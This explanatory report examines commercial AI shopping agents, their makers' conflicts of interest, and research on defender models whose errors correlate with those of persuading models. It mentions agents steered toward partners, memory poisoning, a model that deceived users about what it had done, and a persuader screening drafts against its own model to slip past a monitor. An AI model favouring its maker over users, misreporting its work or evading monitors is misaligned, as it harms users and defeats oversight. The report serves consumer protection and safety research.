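Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel, negotiate, and read or send email if the user allows it. It remembers details about the user, makes suggestions unprompted, and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it every day, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200.

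Muse is free for most uses. Meta plans to charge a business a fee when Muse helps it complete a sale, and expects Muse to earn more per user than its existing apps. Those apps depend on advertising, which earned Meta $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta promises that Muse won't share conversations, or the data on its virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. This is a real concession, because Meta's privacy policy otherwise lets it use the data people share with it to target ads, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). But the promise doesn't affect the fee Meta plans to charge businesses for sales.

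OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse, for subscribers paying $100 a month. In December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Each one has its own computer in the cloud and can work with more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Some of the uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are already close to a defender's work. A Dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill. It might also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, with the user's approval, ask the shop for a refund.

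Subscriptions pay for Dots, but advertising is a growing part of OpenAI's business. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro users see no ads, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers can't see users' chats, and no ads run beside conversations about health or politics, according to Gupta's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

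These promises may not cover a future agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a product for billions of people someday, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Most of those people won't pay $20 a month, and ads already help fund the free version of ChatGPT. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, notes that OpenAI has reserved the right to "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT".

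### What each business model rewards

A sales fee gives Meta a reason to prefer a purchase to no purchase, and an expensive product to a cheap one. Suppose the fee is 3% (a figure chosen only for illustration) and a user asks about a $400 vacuum cleaner. Meta would earn $12 if the user bought it. An honest adviser might say that a $150 model is good enough, which would earn Meta $4.50, or that a local repairman could fix the old one, which would probably earn it nothing. Yet advice not to buy is often the most useful advice a defender can give. If every seller pays the same percentage, the fee gives Meta no reason to prefer one shop to another at the same price. Meta would have such a reason if sellers could bid for Muse's attention with higher fees.

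A subscription fits the user's interests better. The television refund earns OpenAI nothing from the shop, but it gives the user a reason to keep paying. However, each task costs OpenAI money and brings in no extra revenue. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing some of Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power. A careful comparison of two insurance policies costs OpenAI more than a quick one, and the user might not be able to tell from the answer which they got. This may matter less than it seems, since weak wardens protected simulated users almost as well as strong ones did.

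None of this shows that either company's agent misleads anyone. One scandal could drive away people who trust a company's software with their credit cards, so the company has a strong reason to behave well, but that reason is weaker for favoritism that nobody can see.

### The power to define manipulation

Whoever runs a defender decides what it flags. A provider could define manipulation as false deadlines, threats and appeals to guilt, which most people would accept as sensible. A defender using that definition would catch many dishonest salesmen, but it would not flag undisclosed commissions, including any its own provider earned.

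The provider can also change the rules without telling anyone. Suppose a defender flags a sales pitch when it estimates at least a 20% chance of manipulation. The provider then raises the threshold to 40% for shops in its partner program, on the grounds that it has already vetted them. A pitch with an estimated chance of 30% is now flagged only if it comes from a shop outside the program. The remaining flags are as accurate as before. The provider may sincerely believe that its partners are more honest, which would make bad intent very hard to prove.

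Meta has built some checks into Muse. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users also get a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do. These checks help protect users if Muse makes mistakes or a hostile website hijacks it. They would do little to stop Muse from favoring Meta's partners, because Meta controls both agents and buying from a partner is a legitimate action. The record also needn't include cheaper shops that Muse considered but didn't choose.

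In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) ask whether an intermediary represents one side, as a lawyer should, or goes between both, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests it advances and how far it determines what the two sides can do. They argue that today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and largely decide how buyers and sellers can meet. An agent that takes instructions from the buyer and money from the seller looks a lot like a go-between, even if it sounds like the buyer's representative.

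Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to have more power over users than today's platforms do. Targeted advertising works statistically, swaying a few people in a million. An agent that has handled someone's affairs for years could know them as well as a close friend does. People who delegate their shopping also stop checking for themselves. An Airbnb guest can book the next stay directly with the owner, and a shopper can look at a second website, but someone whose agent does all the searching may never learn about other offers. Osmonbekov also observes that Muse could give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover.

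Outsiders as well as providers have an interest in what an agent recommends. Microsoft reported in 2026 that outsiders have tried to bias assistants through the assistants' stored memory.

### Evidence that assistants take sides

There seems to be no published test of whether Muse or Dots favors its maker's partners, but experiments with other assistants show that favoritism is easy to produce. Salvi and colleagues' e-book chatbot and Jiang and colleagues' airline assistant both readily pushed the option the company preferred.

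Both experiments used explicit instructions. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) looked for favoritism that models show without being told to. Its 660 prompts test for six kinds of manipulative design, including brand bias, which means favoring the developer's own products. It tested models from five companies and concluded that some favored their developers' products. This is a reason to test agents for the same bias, but it doesn't show that they have it, because a chatbot that praises its maker in conversation may not favor it when spending a user's money.

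Models can have a political slant as well. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the models as leaning left. The study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. Still, a personal agent with such a slant might flag one party's fundraising emails as emotional manipulation more readily than the other's, even if nobody intended it.

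When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users saw the answers as more neutral. The models may have become fairer, but a model can also sound balanced while it pursues a company's hidden goal, as in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Users' impressions therefore can't show that an agent is neutral. Neither can accuracy, since the two slanted chatbots in the study by He and colleagues were both usually right about headlines.

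### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues want each person to have an "agent advocate", which would represent only the user and have no obligations to a platform. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a social network for its user and pass on the posts without the ads or tracking, or combine feeds from several networks. It could also read an article, decide whether it is worth the price and, if it isn't, provably forget it. In a sale, the buyer and the seller would each have an agent, so neither would depend on a go-between with interests of its own.

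Kapoor and colleagues propose three kinds of public action to bring this about. Governments would help pay for capable models that no platform owns, and for the computing power to run them. Regulators would stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. Open standards would let agents deal with one another, supported by credentials that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it, and by clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion. A clearinghouse that every transaction had to pass through would be quite powerful, but Kapoor and colleagues don't expect it to become a new platform, because it would perform only one function.

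Kapoor and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. People may simply prefer the platforms' agents, which are convenient and have more data and engineers behind them. A small company may start out on the user's side but later give in to the same temptations as a large one. Earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. They reply that agents have an advantage over those attempts because an agent can work with existing sites on its user's behalf, so the user doesn't have to persuade their friends to move to a new one.

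Giving users ownership of their agents wouldn't ensure loyalty, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, whoever owns it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had abandoned a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. A user-owned agent built on a model like that would be untrustworthy even without a commercial conflict of interest.

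Kapoor and colleagues call agent advocates a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. But the platforms would lose, and users might too, because someone has to pay for the agent. Meta says it earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $240 a year. An agent that took no money from sellers might well cost about that much, and many people would choose a free one instead.

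The nonprofit Consumer Reports and Stanford University are collaborating on Loyal Agents, a project aimed at agents that put their users' interests first. Consumer Reports is well suited to this work because it has long bought the products it tests and refused advertising from their makers.

Meta is moving toward part of this design with Muse Confidential VM, which it plans to offer later in 2026. It will encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta can't read them. This would meet much of the demand for privacy, but it wouldn't settle whom the agent works for, because an agent that keeps its user's data private could still recommend a shop that pays its maker.

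### Amazon and Perplexity

A loyal shopping agent is of little use if shops can block it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the best-known test of whether they can. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops for its user. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*).

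On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. Amazon had argued that Perplexity was violating anti-hacking laws by accessing its servers, but the court thought this claim was unlikely to succeed, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that it is the user who accesses the site, by means of the agent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

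Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Perplexity's agent can therefore shop on Amazon for now. The lawsuit was ongoing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026), so the final judgment could still favor Amazon.

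The ruling helps agent advocates because it treats an agent as an extension of the person using it. But lifting a ban on Perplexity doesn't oblige Amazon to make its pages easy for agents to read. The court also didn't have to decide whether Perplexity's agent is loyal to its users, and Perplexity needs revenue of its own. Amazon is right that careless agents can do harm, but it also sells advertising on its pages, which gives it other reasons to want customers to look at them in person.

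Shops and the companies that make agents may reach an agreement without the courts. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a customer's agent deals securely with a shop's agent. The standard could provide much of the openness that Kapoor and colleagues ask for if any agent can use it on equal terms, but it would be an example of the lock-in they warn about if it works best with Muse.

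### A legal duty of loyalty

The law could require an agent's provider to act in the user's interest, much as it requires a lawyer to act in the client's. In the vacuum cleaner example, Meta might still be allowed to collect its fee, but it would break the law if the fee changed the advice. This duty would also discourage a provider from giving its partners a more lenient threshold, because a court could demand to see the change and the reasons for it.

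A breach is difficult to prove, but an investigator could use the method of Jiang and colleagues, running the agent many times with the company's instructions and many times without them, then comparing the recommendations. If the agent recommended the $400 vacuum cleaner in 80% of runs with the instructions and 30% without, the company would need to explain the instructions. This method wouldn't detect favoritism that the model acquired in training, since there would be no unbiased version to compare it with.

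### A choice of defenders and open models

Even if users can switch to a competing agent, they may not, because favoritism is hard to notice. Switching also gets harder over time, because a new agent lacks the information the old one has collected. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying data portability rules so that users can take that information with them. A user could also keep Muse for shopping and have another company's defender review large purchases. The second company should have no deal with the same sellers, or it would have the same reason not to warn the user.

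A model with public weights solves the problem of unseen changes, because anyone can download it and keep running the same copy. Kapoor and colleagues consider such models essential for this reason, though in 2025 they didn't expect capable agents to run on people's own devices for some time. A warden needs less computing power than a full agent, and one of the better small wardens in the simulations can run on a laptop. It could check the purchases that Muse proposes without doing the shopping.

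But users can't tell from public weights what a model learned in training, and a developer could still train it to favor certain products. The license may also forbid uses that hurt the developer's business. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that Meta or Google would welcome agents that used the companies' own models to take revenue from them. A frozen copy also goes out of date, and the user has to decide when to replace it.

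### Outside audits

An auditor can detect favoritism that no single user could. Suppose a defender flags 25% of a certain kind of pitch when it comes from an ordinary shop and 20% when it comes from a partner. An auditor would need about 1,100 pitches from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A user who gets three a week would need 14 years to collect all 2,200. The auditor would pay about $90 to test them, at the four cents per conversation that the warden simulations cost.

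Getting realistic results from an audit is harder than funding it. A personal agent adapts to its user, so it may treat a new account differently from one with two years of email. A provider might also recognize test accounts and treat them better. Auditors would therefore need volunteers with real accounts, or a legal right to test the system from inside. Kapoor and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model for requiring audits of platforms, but in 2025 they thought the United States was unlikely to follow.

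### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to make the agent disclose its conflicts of interest, for example by telling users that Meta receives a fee from this shop. But research on human advisers suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, so they did worse than people who didn't know about the conflict.

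Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found another way disclosure can backfire. Their participants chose between two lotteries, and the adviser earned a bonus if they took the worse one. Participants who learned about the bonus trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Rejecting the advice would have implied that they thought it was corrupt, and they also felt some pressure to help the adviser earn the bonus.

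Both effects may be weaker with software. Few people will buy a product to avoid hurting Muse's feelings, though Meta has given it a fluffy mascot and some users may grow fond of it. Disclosing a fee won't make an agent feel entitled to exaggerate, but its provider might decide that the disclosure excuses a stronger sales pitch. Disclosure made no significant difference in the e-book study, so with chatbots it is more likely to do very little than to backfire.

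Sah and colleagues also found that the pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when participants could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. An independent defender could meet the first condition by telling the user, before Muse pays, that the recommended shop pays Meta a fee. It could add that another shop sells the same vacuum cleaner for $30 less. The price comparison is probably more useful than the disclosure, because the user can act on it without working out how far the fee influenced the advice.

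## Experiments on errors that related models share

A defender from an independent company has no reason to favor the persuader's partners, but it may run on the same model as the persuader or a close relative. If both models classify a misleading sentence as harmless, the defender will let it through even though nobody intended to deceive the user.

Two models have shared lineage if they descend from the same base model, training data or teacher model. The link to a teacher model often comes from distillation, which *Model Maps* (2026), a proposal for documenting model ancestry, defines as training one model to mimic another's output. A persuader and a defender can therefore be related even if different companies sell them.

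### How a shared blind spot weakens a defender

If a developer trains a chatbot never to send anything it classifies as manipulative, any manipulation that remains will be the kind the model misclassifies as honest advice. A defender built on the same model will tend to make the same error. A deliberate manipulator could also exploit this error by screening its drafts with its own model, without needing a copy of the defender or its prompt.

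The effect depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. If two defenders miss shares p₁ and p₂ of manipulative messages, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two defenders each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If their errors correlate at 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, where the first term is the overlap expected by chance and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. Adding the second defender then removes about a third of the first one's misses instead of nine-tenths.

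The same formula applies when a persuader screens its own messages. Suppose the persuader's model misses 10% of manipulative drafts, and the persuader sends only those. A defender that also misses 10% of all manipulative drafts would miss 10% of the messages sent if the two models' errors were independent, and 64% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. If the defender used the same model and prompt as the persuader, it would miss nearly all of them.

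### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on correct answers.

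When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to any reader.

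Coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more on Helm. A shared architecture was associated with another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, the only set for which the researchers knew the models' architectures. But company names may not show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

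These percentages can't go straight into the formula, which requires the rate at which two models are wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for models that judge which of two replies is better. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages from financial texts. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of those were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. The table shows what each correlation would mean for two defenders that each missed 10% of manipulative messages.

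| Pair of models | Error correlation | Share both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading judges from different makers | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Gemini judges | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| A leading judge and an open-weight judge | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, financial passages | 0.75 | 7.8% |
| The two best Qwen models, financial passages | 0.74 | 7.6% |

The two correlations for financial passages can be calculated from the published error counts. In both experiments, leading models from different makers shared about as many errors as models from the same maker. Neither experiment involved manipulation. Some of the shared errors on financial passages may also come from ambiguous text, which would be hard for a defender from any model family.

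### A measure of similarity adjusted for chance

Two accurate models agree often even if they are unrelated, so comparing models by their rate of agreement can be misleading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, CAPA is 0.067 / 0.187, or about 0.36. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so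 two models that are both nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of other models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since models similar to a good judge also tend to be good. But similarity and score were still correlated for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%).

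A model that judges answers without an answer key compares each one with the answer it would have given, so it approves a wrong answer whenever it shares the mistake. A defender that checks a persuader's claims from memory has the same weakness. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 18 models from six families. They estimated how often two models should fail together given the difficulty of each question, then measured how far the actual rate exceeded that estimate, giving more weight to easy questions. Models tended to give more unjustified approval when judging models with which they had a larger excess of shared failures (a correlation of 0.51).

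### Whether better models share more errors

Two of the 2025 studies found that similarity grows with capability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for company and, where known, architecture. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

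*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) partly supports this. The correlation between errors was 0.36 higher among leading GPT, Claude and Grok judges than among open-weight judges, but the leading judges made fewer errors in total.

Other results, however, suggest that weaker models can share more errors than stronger ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 62 tasks and found the tightest cluster among the weaker ones, whose deviations correlated at 0.90 on average and at 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that shared one timeout fault, and the strongest models produced none of them. That study also found programs that failed different tests because of the same fault, so errors can look more varied than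 they are.

These findings are compatible if better models stop making simple mistakes and the mistakes they still make are ones that most good models share. A defender would then have fewer misses overall but benefit less from adding a second leading model. The trend is fairly well supported for exam-style questions, but nobody seems to have tested it on manipulative messages.

### A shared taste for text written by models

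Related models might also share preferences that affect what a defender recommends. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) started with human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote their own descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Item, with AI text by GPT-4 | Models chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
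|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people took part, about six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. The gap for products is still too large to dismiss easily. A defender that compares two funds by reading their brochures could give one an advantage unrelated to its fees or returns, because an AI wrote its brochure.

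Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to test whether each model favors its own writing. Some models write more appealing descriptions than others, and some choose AI text more often in general, so he removed both effects. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

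Switching to a defender from another maker would therefore do little to reduce this bias. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his calculations use public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. He also cites studies in which AI judges favored other models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, so being from the same family may matter more when models grade answers than when they choose between advertisements.

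### Traits passed on through training data

Common ancestry can also give two models the same odd preference. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the cat.

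According to Cloud and colleagues' theory, this transfer happens because the teacher and student start with the same internal weights, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves its other behavior toward the teacher's. They found little or no transfer through numbers between models built on different base models.

Later experiments confirm that sharing a base model makes a large difference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences while instructed to love cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters. A student with the same base got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests,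 but a student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Preferences can also transfer between models that don't share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models, and found some transfer in every case. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the typical gain fell from 35.3 percentage points to 0.8.

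Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in training, and when they retrained all of the model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when retraining all the weights, so doing this doesn't remove it in every model.

A defensive assistant could acquire a preference that nobody intended it to have. Suppose a company trains a shopping chatbot that comes to favor one brand, then uses the chatbot's output to train a defender built on the same base model. Deleting every mention of the brand from the training text might not prevent the defender from acquiring the preference, and it would then not flag the chatbot's recommendations as biased. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments mostly used harmless preferences such as favorite animals. *Regularization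 Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, which developers usually train on, so the hypothesis also extends to defenders built on a different base model.

### Wardens from the persuader's own family

In the main simulations of the warden experiments, the wardens worked well even though they came from the persuader's model family, and they worked best when they were the same model as the persuader. At first sight, these results suggest that shared lineage matters little.

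But Wachowiak and colleagues gave the persuaders their hidden goals in prompts that the wardens never saw. The persuader and the warden shared abilities, but not a flaw or a goal. A warden without the broker's goal could work out which fund was best, just as Jiang and colleagues' airline assistant recommended the refund when it had no hidden instruction.

If the preference for expensive funds came from training instead, the broker would sincerely recommend Fund B, and a warden with the same training would probably recommend it too, even if it answered independently. Comparing the two recommendations would then not reveal the preference.

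The good result for identical models doesn't rule out that shared lineage weakens a warden, even against prompted manipulation. The warden that was the same model as the persuader was also the most capable one, and its greater skill could have hidden some harm from shared blind spots. The persuaders also didn't select messages that their own model classified as innocent, which is how a manipulator would exploit those blind spots.

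Wachowiak and colleagues may already have data that could answer part of the question. In a second set of simulations, they tested small wardens from seven model families against persuaders from three of those families, Claude, Gemini and GPT. They report how well each warden did overall, but not whether wardens did worse against persuaders from their own family. Żatuchin's method would suit these data because it separates any effect of sharing a family from how persuasive each persuader is and how good each warden is. Only three of the 21 pairings would be within a family, so the analysis could detect only a large effect.

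Researchers could test this more directly by building the flaw into a model. They could train the model to favor high-fee funds, with no instruction to manipulate anyone, and use it as the adviser. Each user would get a defender made from the same flawed model, from the same base model without the flawed training, or from an unrelated base model. The researchers would first check that the three defenders were equally good at catching ordinary, prompted manipulation. If the flawed defender then missed far more of the bad advice than the one with the same base but no flawed training, the inherited flaw would be the cause. If that second defender missed more than the unrelated one, sharing a base model would itself make a defender less effective.

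Some advisers should be honest, as in any test of a defender, and recommend an expensive fund for a good reason. Another version of the experiment could let the adviser write several drafts and send the one its own model rates as most harmless.

### Defenders from other makers

Choosing a defensive assistant from another company is the simplest precaution, and it probably helps most against flaws specific to one model. The animal experiments suggest that these flaws spread much less easily between models with different base models, at least through data as sparse as lists of numbers. Another company's assistant also wouldn't share a flaw that came from the first company's own training choices.

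Using a defensive assistant from a different maker helps much less against errors common to the whole industry. Makers train on similar data, use similar methods to make models helpful, and learn from each other's outputs, which Kuai and colleagues consider likely sources of shared errors. Among the leading judge models, errors correlated about as strongly across makers as within one. Few companies make leading models, so a user may not find one whose errors are much more independent.

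Buyers could measure how independent two models are instead of inferring it from the brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended questions. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program saves more space by handling their replies together. The researchers adjusted for the mix of characters each model uses, then checked how often pairs made the same mistakes on ten other tests. Shared errors beyond chance were 48% lower among the most different fifth of pairs than among the most similar fifth. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference.

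This wouldn't guarantee an independent defender, because the association was modest and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. But the comparison requires only ordinary replies, so a consumer group could run it without access to the models' training data.

A weaker model can be a better second defender than another leading one. If a leading model misses 10% of manipulative messages, a weaker one misses 25%, and their errors correlate at only 0.07, about 3.4% of the messages get past both. With two leading models that each miss 10% and whose errors correlate at 0.42, about 4.8% do. However, the weaker model will probably raise more false alarms.

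### Several defenders at once

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that models in groups of three also tended to fail together, and confidently, on medical questions.

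Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to models whose errors resembled those of the other judges or of the model under review, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. To set such weights, designers of a defensive assistant would need messages already known to be manipulative or honest, and the weights might stop working when a provider updated its model.

A user could instead see a warning whenever any defender raises one. This catches more manipulation but adds false alarms. If two defenders each wrongly flag 5% of honest messages, the user gets false alarms on 9.75% of those messages when the errors are independent and on 7.8% when they correlate at 0.42. Defenders with independent errors therefore miss less manipulation but interrupt the user more often.

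### Simple rules and human checks

A different kind of tool may share fewer errors with the persuader than another chatbot would. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that large language models misclassified the same documents as each other more often than they misclassified the same documents as RoBERTa, an older type of language model used for classification. Simple rules don't depend on a model's judgment at all. A program could list the annual fee of every fund the user considers, or hold any payment to a new recipient for a day. Both would work even if the persuader and the defender both rated Fund B the best choice.

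Rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated. A fee table does nothing about a fund that is cheap but far too risky, and a seller who knows that the program checks only annual fees can move the cost into an exit charge. Rules therefore suit payments, passwords and fees much better than political arguments.

People are another source of different errors, and a second person may add more independent information than a second chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap is only approximate.

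The person also has to judge independently. A daughter who reads her father's whole conversation with the broker may find it as convincing as he did, and if she asks a chatbot, it may repeat the defender's error. She would do better to look at the available funds, their fees and the date her father needs the money, and choose a fund before reading any recommendation. Few people would do this for every purchase, but it is a reasonable precaution before moving someone's savings.
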